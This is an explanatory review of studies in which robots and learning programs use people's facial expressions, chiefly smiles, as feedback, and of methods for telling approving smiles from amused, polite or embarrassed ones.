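In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used a similar rule without the stickers. They had a person watch a small car robot learn to navigate a maze while a camera filmed the person's face. Software sorted each expression into one of eight categories. A happy face scored +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness each scored −1.

The program also received a reward from the maze itself, and combined the two when it chose a move:

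score for a move = expected reward from the maze + *w* × expected feedback from the person

Arakawa and colleagues wanted the person to guide the robot at first and then be free to leave, so they started the weight *w* at 1 and shrank it by 0.01 percent at every step, which halved it about every 7,000 steps.

The software misread about 15 percent of expressions, mistaking praise for criticism or the reverse, but the car still learned the maze. The researchers present this as a demonstration and give no figures for how quickly the car learned.

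These errors affect only the first premise, that the face shows a smile. If the person looked happy after every good move and unhappy after every bad one, misreading 15 percent of faces would give *p* = 0.85 and *q* = 0.15, still a wide gap. A person who laughed whenever the car hit a wall would raise *q* even if the software read every face correctly. The maze reward would probably correct the car eventually, because the weight on the person's feedback fades.

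Arakawa and colleagues studied delayed reactions separately, using a simulated observer that praised every move towards the goal. Adding this praise to the maze's reward made the program learn faster when the praise came immediately, but not when most of it came one or two steps late. Their own method worked better with delayed praise because it spread each piece of feedback over several recent moves.

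### A bonus for views that made drivers smile

Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, also decided in advance what value to give a smile, but nobody in their study was reacting to a robot. They asked five people to explore a simulated maze by car for about 11 minutes each, and filmed their faces. They then trained a network to predict how likely a driver was to smile, based on the view ahead.

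A second program had learned to steer by copying a human driver. At each moment it gave a probability to each of five steering angles, and the researchers added a bonus for predicted smiles:

score for an angle = probability from the copied driving + 6 × predicted smile

| Driving program | Average time before a crash | Average area covered before a crash | Crashes in 2,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
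| Copied driving only | 53 seconds | 727 m² | 38 |
| With a bonus for predicted smiles | 80 seconds | 1,059 m² | 27 |
| With a bonus based on predicted stress | 88 seconds | 953 m² | 23 |

The smile bonus clearly helped. With it, the car drove for longer before crashing and so covered more new ground in total, but it covered slightly less per second. The network may therefore mainly have learned to recognize open road. Zadok and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to curiosity, since they regard smiles as a rough sign of the pleasure of discovery.

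The researchers also chose the weight of 6 by trying several weights in the same driving test and keeping the best. That could make the bonus look better than it should compared with plain copying, which had no such weight to adjust.

The researchers did not investigate why the drivers smiled. If the drivers had found crashes funny, as people in bumper cars do, the same bonus could have taught the car to drive into walls. The method worked because these five people apparently smiled more at views that showed a way forward.

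### Learning the meaning from button presses

The earliest of these systems gave smiles no fixed value. *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) simulated a problem in controlling prosthetic arms, in which a program has to choose the grip its user wants for each object. The user had no button for praise, only one that gave the program a reward of −5 and sent it back to choose again.

The program's only input was the position of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, so it had no information about which object it faced or which grip it had selected. It learned to predict from these points how much criticism the user would give by pressing a button, and it chose actions that led to expressions predicting less criticism. A smile gained value only if fewer button presses followed it. If the user had consistently frowned at good grips and smiled at bad ones, the program could have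 learned that pattern instead.

In the hardest test, each of the 15 rounds used a new object. The user pressed the button 137 times on average with the program that used the face, and 624 times with one that learned from the button alone. The program that used the face had learned to try one grip after another until the user looked pleased, and then to move forward.

The comparison put the other program at a disadvantage because it identified each object only by a label, so it could not use what it had learned from earlier objects to choose a grip for a new one. In easier tests with only two grips, it did better than the program that used the face.

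All these results came from a single trained user. Veeriah and colleagues had asked for simple, repeatable expressions of pleasure or displeasure, so the user's smile was more a deliberate signal than a spontaneous reaction. Someone who smiled politely at a wrong grip and then pressed the button would have taught the program that smiles were a poor sign of a correct grip.

Li and colleagues used the same principle with far more people. They invited visitors aged 6 to 72 at a science museum in Amsterdam to train a character in a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. The visitors pressed one key for good behavior and another for bad. Of 561 participants, 498 gave usable data.

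The researchers told about half of these people that happy and sad faces would also count as positive and negative feedback, but the character learned only from the keys. Some people also saw a leaderboard comparing their character with those of the relatives or friends training alongside them.

Afterwards, the researchers took the two seconds of video around each keypress and trained a network to predict which key the person had pressed. They tested it on people whose faces it had not been trained on.

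| Group | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Told that faces would count | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Guessing would have been right about half the time. The first row is encouraging because the keys recorded something close to approval, and even people who weren't told to use their faces showed some of what they wanted. The predictions were best when people had a reason to exaggerate and a rival to beat, which most owners of household robots won't have.

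Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded games, replacing each keypress with the network's prediction. With the most expressive group, the character scored about 10, compared with about 20 when it learned from the actual keypresses, simplified to positive or negative. With the other three groups, it did only slightly better than with random feedback.

These scores don't fully measure how well the character learned what people wanted. After a while, many trainers began teaching it things that earned no points, such as picking up mushrooms, and its score fell.

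The replay also made the task easier because the network used only moments when someone had pressed a key, so it never had to determine whether a smile was about the game. Li and colleagues said they had not yet tested the system live partly because this third premise, that the smile is about the game, is hard to judge.

### Checking smiles against ratings

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used viewers' facial expressions to improve a program that draws simple sketches of things such as cats and crabs. To check what the expressions meant, they first had seven people rate 30 sketches while software measured their faces. Higher ratings went with expressions the software classed as amusement (a correlation of 0.55) and contentment (0.58), and lower ratings with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41).

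With 30 sketches, the true correlation for amusement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. But the check gave the researchers evidence for the direction of the correlation, which Arakawa and colleagues had assumed.

They then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and trained the program to draw sketches that would increase amusement and contentment and reduce the other two. It learned, for example, to draw cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers. New viewers looked more amused and less sad when they saw the new sketches. In a separate test that compared new sketches with ones by the original program, people chose the new sketch 2,843 times and the original program's sketch 1,770 times.

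The second test matters most because a program trained to produce smiles could have passed the first with sketches that were merely ridiculous. People's preferences show that they also thought the sketches were better.

The program succeeded although many smiles had nothing to do with the quality of the sketches. Viewers smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures, and at their own faces on the webcam. These smiles probably did limited harm, because they could occur with any sketch and the researchers measured each expression against the person's own average. One viewer smiled broadly at a drawing that was no better than a scribble. If viewers had often found bad drawings that funny, the program could have learned to produce them.

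### Reactions from people who were not teaching

The participants in the 2020 EMPATHIC study were not trying to teach, so Cui and colleagues used money to establish what the participants wanted.

In one study, 17 people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, but lost $1 if it hit a roadblock and $5 if it hit a parked car. Each participant started with $12, spent it on leasing taxis for three sessions, and received a gift card worth whatever the taxis earned. Poker chips on the table showed the gains and losses.

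The researchers told participants only that they were recording reactions "for research purposes". They had programmed the taxi to sometimes pursue passengers and sometimes pursue roadblocks or parked cars, so everyone had both good and bad events to react to. Participants could choose their taxi, but the choice changed only its appearance.

To test whether people could read these faces, six of the researchers first watched recordings alongside a version of the game in which colored shapes hid each object's identity, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. The mean was 0.209, equivalent to putting about 60 percent of pairs in the right order. Only one of the six did significantly better than chance, with a score of 0.569, or about 78 percent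 of pairs.

Two of the researchers also marked every smile, pout, raised eyebrow, frown, nod, head shake and eye-roll in the recordings, without seeing the game. Frowns tended to go with bad events and nods with good ones. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but were not strongly related to either kind of event. *p* and *q* were probably close, so a smile would have been nearly useless on its own.

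This is some of the most direct evidence against treating smiles as praise, because the payments made it fairly clear which events people wanted repeated. Still, the sums were small, and a student might have enjoyed watching a taxi hit a parked car enough to smile despite losing $5. The study also doesn't report how often people smiled at each kind of event, so it can't show whether they smiled slightly more at the good ones.

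### A reaction mapping

Cui and colleagues trained a network on the recordings to predict whether an event had been worth +6, −1 or −5, using facial action units and head movements over a short period. They call this a reaction mapping. They did not assign a meaning to any expression, so a smile could affect the prediction differently depending on the rest of the face and the movement of the head.

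The mapping used information only about the person, not the game. To work out the value of each object, the researchers started with equal confidence in all six possible rankings, then adjusted their confidence in each ranking based on the mapping's output for each reaction. The resulting rankings were significantly better than chance on sessions the researchers had kept out of the training. In a similar test, the mapping generally did badly with the participants whose faces the researchers had also found hard to read.

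The researchers next let the taxi learn from live reactions. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, they tested it at home on 10 unpaid friends who had not practiced the game. In nine sessions, the taxi earned more than one driving at random. Seven sessions ended with the program favoring a ranking that put passengers first, which leads to the best driving.

Two of the six possible rankings put passengers first, so guessing would rank them first in about three sessions out of ten, and in seven or more only about 2 percent of the time. However, the program became confident that passengers were best in only three sessions.

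The last test used a real robot arm that was supposed to put aluminum cans into a recycling bin. It earned $2 for each can and lost $1 for anything else. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven of the eight short performances that the researchers had programmed. The mapping, trained only on reactions to the taxi, scored how positive people looked during each performance. Averaged over all participants, these scores ranked the eight performances well, with a τ of 0.70.

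This suggests that some of the meaning of faces carries over from one task to another. But the ranking pooled up to 14 people's reactions to each performance, and the mapping had already been trained on those people's faces. A household robot would often have to interpret a single reaction from one owner.

Cui and colleagues compared their mapping with guessing but did not test a program that scored every smile as +1. Their count of gestures suggests that such a program would have done poorly with the taxi, but the experiment doesn't show how much better the mapping would have done.

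### Whether earlier systems treated every smile as praise

Cui and colleagues write that their finding about smiles contradicts the assumption, in four earlier studies, that a smile should always count as positive feedback, but only some of those studies contain that assumption.

| System | What determined how a smile counted | Does the charge fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Veeriah and colleagues | The user's button presses | No |
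| Arakawa and colleagues | A fixed rule, with a happy face worth +1 | Yes |
| Zadok and colleagues | A fixed rule, with more predicted smiling always better | Mostly |
| Li and colleagues | The trainers' keypresses | No |

Zadok and colleagues rewarded every predicted smile, but they call smiles "complex" and used them to encourage exploration, not to judge whether someone approved of what the car did. Li and colleagues told half their participants that happy faces would count as positive, which may be what Cui and colleagues had in mind. But Li and colleagues' network still learned from the key presses, so it could have learned that some smiles went with the negative key.

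Elsewhere in the same paper, Cui and colleagues accurately describe Veeriah and colleagues' method as learning from "manual negative feedback", so their criticism of that study looks like a slip. The criticism would better fit Jaques and colleagues' final program, which counted more amusement as an improvement in every sketch, although Jaques and colleagues had at least checked the direction of that relationship first.

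The more important difference may be whether people had been told to signal approval with their faces. Veeriah and colleagues' user, and half of Li and colleagues' trainers, had instructions to show approval by looking pleased, so their smiles meant approval by agreement, much as a thumbs up does. The participants who watched the taxi had no such agreement, so they also smiled for other reasons.

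### When laughter is the goal

A fixed rule for interpreting smiles and laughter is much safer for a robot comedian. Weber and colleagues used one for a joke-telling robot that learned what made its listeners laugh. They defined its reward as half the average strength of the smile plus half that of the laughter. They measured both from the punchline onwards, because earlier research had found that people react most strongly just after it. For grimaces and funny noises, which have no punchline, they measured from the beginning.

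The robot had 108 jokes of three types, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds, which it could also combine. It learned which category to choose and then picked an example at random, which kept it from repeating its most successful joke. A listener who laughs at a joke usually wants another like it, and the robot's choices matched this preference fairly well.

The fourth premise therefore mostly holds here, because the listener wants the robot to amuse them. The second can still fail, because a kind listener may laugh politely at a terrible pun, and the robot would then tell more puns. Weber and colleagues also found that listeners who had formed an opinion of the robot didn't easily change it, so a robot misled early on by polite laughter might have trouble recovering.

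In *Shaping a social robot's humor*, Ritschel and André (2018) proposed extending the approach to jokes that the robot makes up as it goes along. Such a robot will probably tell more bad jokes, which makes it more important to distinguish polite laughs from real ones.

### Later systems

Later research gives more reason to doubt that smiles measure quality. Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023), in *FERGI*, filmed 33 people looking at 2,827 pictures that an image generator had made from their own descriptions. The participants looked at each of their pictures for five seconds and then rated it from 1 to 7.

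The smile movement, AU12, correlated only very weakly with the rating, at about 0.08. It correlated somewhat more with how far the rating was from the middle of the scale, at about 0.14, so people smiled slightly more at pictures they thought were very good or very bad. Lowered eyebrows correlated more strongly with the rating than smiling did, at about −0.18.

People also reported how each picture made them feel. AU12 was stronger for pictures they called amusing or surprising and weaker for disappointing ones, but it wasn't significantly related to whether they felt satisfied. A picture of a horse with five legs, for example, could amuse and surprise people without matching what they had asked for.

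These correlations are far below the 0.55 between amusement and ratings in Jaques and colleagues' first check. Their small sample may explain part of the difference. Another reason may be that a good sketch of a cat is charming, while a realistic picture can be excellent without making anyone smile. A rule that worked for sketches would therefore be risky to apply to other pictures, and even riskier to apply to reactions to dropped cups.

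Feng and colleagues still used faces, training a network to predict people's preferences from many facial movements together, much as Cui and colleagues had predicted events in the taxi game. Adding the network's scores to those of existing programs, which rate a picture from the image and its description, made the results match people's preferences more closely.

Other researchers, such as Parreira and colleagues, use faces to detect errors without trying to infer what the person would prefer. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses brain signals instead of faces. Its simulated robot arm learned to move objects around obstacles about as well as one trained with a detailed, hand-written reward. A polite smile can't mislead such a system, but engineers would still have to check whether the brain signals reflect approval or something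 else, such as surprise.

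## Telling approving smiles from the others

To tell an approving smile from other smiles, a robot can examine the rest of the face, the timing of the smile, or what was happening at the time. It can also ask the person.

### Raised cheeks

The oldest method is to count only Duchenne smiles, which include raised cheeks (AU6). It relies on AU6 being hard to fake. Most people can raise their lip corners on purpose, but Frank and Ekman speculated that only about 20 percent can control AU6 at will, according to *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles*.

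Some evidence supports the method, including the film experiment in *The Duchenne smile*. Frank and colleagues point out that several studies found no difference between situations when they counted all smiles together, so ignoring the cheeks can hide a real pattern. *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood* (2021) goes further, arguing that the Duchenne smile evolved to show others that someone is lastingly happy, and that unhappy people find it hard to produce.

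People seem to produce Duchenne smiles on request fairly easily. In *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?*, Krumhuber and Manstead (2009) found that Duchenne smiles were about as common among smiles posed on instruction as among spontaneous smiles at amusing material. *The Psychologist* describes a similar result from Gunnery and colleagues, who had 96 students act out real pleasure, such as at a good exam grade, and fake pleasure, such as at an unwanted present. Coders classed 31 percent of the "real" smiles and 24 percent of the "fake" ones as Duchenne smiles. The students were acting in both cases, so these rates may not apply to real pleasure.

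It is more important for a robot to know what people feel than whether they are posing. Carnegie Mellon University describes a more relevant test by Girard, Morency, Cohn and Yin (2021). They recorded 136 volunteers during tasks designed to cause amusement, embarrassment, fear or physical pain, and asked them after each task how strongly they had felt various emotions. Raised cheeks gave some information about positive emotion, but other features of the smile already gave the same information, and the usefulness of raised cheeks depended heavily on the situation.

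Girard, Shandar and colleagues, in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, had already found a likely reason, which is that strong smiles tend to include raised cheeks (AU6) whatever the person feels. When they accounted for the strength of the smile, the link between AU6 and reported amusement became much weaker. This explanation also fits the finding in *Darwin's Duchenne* (Mattson, Cohn and colleagues, 2013) that six-month-olds tightened the muscles around their eyes during both stronger smiles and stronger crying faces.

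*More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* re-examined the evidence for the honest-signal theory and found no study that clearly showed that Duchenne smiles indicate only felt positive emotion. But a sign can be useful without being perfect. Raised cheeks are probably a modest sign of enjoyment, mainly because people smile harder when they are enjoying themselves.

Software that detected enjoyment perfectly would still misread amusement at a mistake as approval, and it could make the robot's learning worse. Suppose an owner smiles with pleasure at 10 percent of the robot's successes, with amusement at 30 percent of its mistakes, and politely 20 percent of the time, whatever the robot does.

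| Smiles the robot counts | *p* | *q* | Trials of each action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smiles | 0.28 | 0.44 | 70 |
| Only smiles of enjoyment | 0.10 | 0.30 | 30 |

Filtering out polite smiles removes noise but leaves smiles of amusement, including those at the robot's mistakes. A robot that treated enjoyment as praise would therefore learn to make mistakes in fewer than half as many trials as it would without the filter.

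### Timing and accompanying movements

Krumhuber and Manstead also showed some of their smiles to other people, who generally rated the spontaneous and posed ones differently. Viewers had more trouble telling them apart in still pictures. Raised cheeks predicted the ratings less well than three other features: how lopsided the smile was, how long it stayed at its peak, and whether the face also made movements that don't belong to a happy expression. Raised cheeks mattered only when viewers saw a still picture or just the upper half of the face.

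Krumhuber and Kappas (2005), in *Moving Smiles*, varied the timing of computer-generated Duchenne smiles. Viewers' ratings of genuineness changed steadily with how long a smile took to appear, how long it stayed at its peak and how long it took to fade. A program that checked only for AU6 and AU12 would have treated all these smiles alike.

People also act on such cues. *Temporal Aspects of Facial Displays* (Krumhuber, 2007) reports that in games played for money, the timing of a player's smile affected whether others chose and cooperated with that player. They did not necessarily judge the smiles correctly. According to *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition*, people distinguish genuine from posed smiles with about 55 percent accuracy in some studies and closer to 70 percent in others.

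Most research on the timing of smiles separates spontaneous smiles from posed ones. This could help a robot discount polite smiles, but it would help much less with amusement, since people's laughter when a robot drops a cup is usually spontaneous. The frustrated smiles that Hoque and colleagues studied, which appeared and faded quickly, are more useful evidence for a robot because the researchers knew what had provoked them.

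Other movements can help narrow the possibilities. Someone who smiles while looking down and turning away may be embarrassed, but they may also be looking at something on the floor, such as a broken cup. Someone who smiles with lowered eyebrows may be annoyed, but people also lower their eyebrows when they concentrate. Movements around the eyes are easy to confuse too. *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles* distinguishes AU6 from AU7, which tightens the eyelids and can accompany a smile without enjoyment.

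A cautious robot could treat these signs as reasons not to count a smile as praise, without counting it as criticism either. It would lose one piece of evidence if the smile was sincere, but it would avoid reinforcing whatever had embarrassed the person if the smile was an embarrassed one.

### What happened before and after the smile

The robot can usually compare what happened with what it was trying to do, which can matter more than people's faces. If it was carrying a cup and its gripper is suddenly empty, something has probably gone wrong, even if everyone in the room is laughing. But this works only for failures that the robot can detect. If it mishears "tea" as "coffee" and delivers coffee, it will record a success.

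A robot can also use its own movements to judge whether a reaction is about its behavior. Stiber and colleagues' 2025 error detector ignores a reaction unless the robot is moving or has moved in the past three seconds. This should exclude an owner's smile at a phone while the robot stands idle, but not a smile at a guest while the robot works. It could also exclude late reactions like those of the coffee robot's customers, because some robots would have stopped moving by then.

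A person's next action is often more informative than the smile. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, used this idea to label 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. Their coders marked 414 errors in which the machine departed from its design, such as by failing to answer, and separately marked 224 occasions when a person interrupted to correct the machine. The two sets of labels overlap only partly, because people let some errors pass and objected to behavior the designers had intended. The corrections are closer to a record of disapproval because they depend on what the person wanted.

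Suppose people correct 60 percent of unwanted actions and also 5 percent of wanted ones, perhaps because they change their minds. A robot is 80 percent confident that it did what its owner wanted, and the owner's smile is no evidence either way. The robot's confidence should fall to 25 percent if the owner then corrects it, but rise only to about 90 percent if the owner does not.

A smile is fairly easy to interpret when a correction such as "no, the other one" follows it, but harder when the person says nothing. Some mistakes can't be corrected. If the robot drops a cup, its owner may say nothing and fetch a broom, and the robot would have to recognize that as a bad sign. Other people hold back corrections out of politeness. One of Stiber and colleagues' participants said, "I feel uncomfortable saying that it did something wrong."

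The robot can also take into account who else is present. If it keeps separate estimates of *p* and *q* for when the owner is alone and when there are guests, it won't treat the extra smiling at a dinner party as extra praise, but it will have less data for each estimate. With two social settings and five tasks, it needs ten pairs of estimates for a single owner.

### Detecting that something went wrong

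Several recent systems don't try to interpret the smile. They learn from the whole reaction to detect whether an error has occurred.

Stiber and colleagues tested their system with 28 people who built a bench with a robot arm and then told it how to pack groceries and office supplies. For half of them, the robot responded only when they reported an error aloud. For the other half, it also monitored their faces and speech for reactions. When more than half of a four-second stretch of video suggested an error, the robot stopped to check with the person.

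| | Building: reports only | Building: reports and reactions | Packing: reports only | Packing: reports and reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay before detection | 11.2 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Errors detected | 100% | 100% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Errors detected from reactions | Not used | 38.5% | Not used | 53.8% |

The totals include errors that people reported aloud, so they are less impressive than they look. The reactions also include speech, such as remarks too vague to count as a report. Faces alone revealed about 23 percent of the errors during building and 46 percent during packing. The packing figure is more encouraging because Stiber and colleagues had trained the face program on assembly tasks, not packing.

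The gain in speed came partly from people reporting errors aloud sooner when the robot also asked questions. During packing, they did so after 4.0 seconds, compared with 6.7 seconds without the questions. The questions may have made them feel that the robot would listen.

The neckband study by Parreira and colleagues examined how well such programs work on new people. The neckband's cameras filmed the wearer's chin and cheeks, and software reconstructed 52 facial movements and the angle of the head. A second program used these to judge whether the wearer was watching a failure.

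| Source of the facial measurements | Accuracy on new people | Accuracy after training on 5% of that person's data |
|---|---|---|
| Neckband | 65.8% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary camera | 60.6% | 78.8% |

About 58 percent of the frames came from videos without a failure, so always answering "no failure" would have been right about that often. Compared with that baseline, the ordinary camera was hardly useful with new people.

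Training on data from the same person seems to help a lot, but the second column probably overstates how much. The researchers chose each person's training data at random from the same recordings they used for testing, so the program could have learned how someone held their head during a particular video and recognized the video rather than the reaction. A fairer test would use videos that weren't in that person's training data.

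A robot's mistakes in conversation may produce even fewer detectable reactions. In the recipe conversations that Janssens and colleagues studied, the robot head made mistakes by interrupting, giving too much or too little information, and making irrelevant comments. Their programs could not pick out the turns that participants had marked as mistakes.

Janssens and colleagues tested whether the method itself was at fault by training it on 139 short online clips of people who looked either obviously confused or neutral. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing, so it could recognize a clearly confused face. People who watched the recipe conversations without sound did not agree with one another about which ones contained a mistake. The researchers conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it, a problem that better software for reading faces wouldn't solve.

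The ERR@HRI challenges, in which research teams compete to detect robots' errors, show that the task is still difficult. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, Cao and colleagues ran the second, and *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third. Each time, the organizers supplied a basic program for the teams to beat. The F1 scores in the table account for both missed and false detections on a scale from zero to one.

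| Year | Recordings | What the program had to detect | Organizers' result on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 people with a robot well-being coach | The robot's mistakes | F1 of 0.54 |
| 2024 | Same recordings | Awkwardness in the person | F1 of 0.57 |
| 2025 | 42 people in conversation with a machine | Departures from the machine's design | 39.5% detected, 163 false alarms |
| 2025 | Same recordings | People's corrections | 29.0% detected, 97 false alarms |
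| 2026 | 45 people watching videos, most showing a failure | Whether the video showed a failure | F1 of 0.50 |
| 2026 | 29 people watching videos cut off before the outcome | Whether the person expected it to end badly | 0.56, where 0.5 means guessing |

Each year, some teams did better than the organizers' program. Three beat it on at least one task in 2026, although Parreira and colleagues don't give their scores. The winning entry in 2024, *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*, relied heavily on who spoke when, and adding information about posture made it less accurate. Since the coach's mistakes included interrupting people and failing to answer them, the winning program may have partly detected the mistakes rather than people's reactions to them.

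In 2025, the program also raised 163 false alarms in 20 conversations. If these conversations were of average length, that is almost one a minute.

For a robot that learns from reward, a working error detector would still be a clear improvement on treating smiles as praise. The robot could give a dropped cup a low score whether the owner laughed from amusement, embarrassment or frustration. The detector needn't be very accurate. Suppose it detects 40 percent of unwanted actions and raises a false alarm after 10 percent of wanted ones. If the robot scores an action 1 when there is no alarm and 0 when there is, wanted actions average 0.9 and unwanted ones 0.6. By the earlier formula, the robot needs about 15 trials of each action to tell them apart.

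But a robot can't learn from an alarm which action was wrong, how much it mattered, or what the person wanted instead. The absence of an alarm doesn't mean approval either. An owner may find two ways of folding towels acceptable but strongly prefer one, and an error detector would score both the same.

The programs also learn whatever definition of an error their training labels use. In the neckband study, the researchers labeled each reaction by the kind of video the viewer was watching, regardless of what the viewer thought of it. A program trained this way would probably count a toy robot's fall as a failure, even if the child watching wanted the robot to fall again.

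### Asking the person

Stiber and colleagues' robot asks questions to confirm an error. A robot could ask a slightly different question to learn what its owner's smiles mean during a particular task. When the owner smiles, the robot would name what it had just done and ask whether to do it again, as in "Should I carry cups that way next time?" If it asked "Did you like that?", an amused owner might truthfully say yes without wanting the robot to repeat the action.

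The robot must ask after a random sample of actions that drew no smile, as well as after smiles. Otherwise, if the owner said yes to 40 percent of the questions asked after smiles, the robot couldn't tell whether that was higher or lower than usual.

Suppose the robot performs 200 actions and the owner smiles after 40 of them. The robot asks about all 40 and a random quarter of the other 160.

| | Actions | Questions | "Yes" | "No" | Estimated wanted | Estimated unwanted |
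|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 40 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| No smile | 160 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 144 | 16 |

In the second row, each answer stands for four actions. That gives an estimated 160 wanted actions and 40 unwanted ones in total, so the robot can calculate:

*p* = 16 / 160 = 0.10

*q* = 24 / 40 = 0.60

The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.17, so this owner's smile is strong evidence against approval. The estimate of *q* is rough because it depends on only four "no" answers after actions without a smile. The true value could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.8, but even 0.4 is well above *p*.

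The robot would ask its owner 80 questions over 200 actions, which is eight a day for ten days at 20 actions a day. At five seconds each, the answers would take less than seven minutes altogether, though the interruptions may bother people more than the lost time. After those ten days, the robot could ask about one action in 20, or one a day, to check whether the rates had changed.

Smiles can help the robot decide when to ask for a direct answer, even when they are a poor reason to reward an action. In this example, the 40 questions after smiles uncovered 24 unwanted actions, while 40 questions at random would have uncovered about eight.

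There is some evidence that people would accept the questions. In Stiber and colleagues' building task, participants gave the handling of errors a median rating of 6.25 out of 7 when the robot asked questions, compared with 5 when it didn't. Some even liked the questions that turned out to be unnecessary, and one said they made the robot feel like a teammate. But each session lasted only about 50 minutes, and the researchers don't report how many unnecessary questions the robot asked. The robot also became temporarily less sensitive after someone said nothing was wrong, which would have limited interruptions.

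The answers can be misleading too. A polite owner may say yes to avoid criticizing the robot, especially in front of guests. An owner who is still laughing may say yes as a joke. The robot can reduce the risk of a joking answer by asking again before it next carries a cup, but it would have to remember which smile the answer was about.

The robot's questions could also change how often people smile. People may smile at the question itself, so the robot should exclude those smiles from its count. If every smile brings a question, some owners may learn to suppress their smiles, which would lower both *p* and *q*.

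The number of questions also grows with the size of the household. Four people and five tasks require 20 pairs of estimates, or 1,600 questions at the rate in the example. A practical robot would have to start with estimates from other people or similar tasks and adjust them as each person answered. It would also need to ask most often about tasks where misreading a smile could do the most damage.
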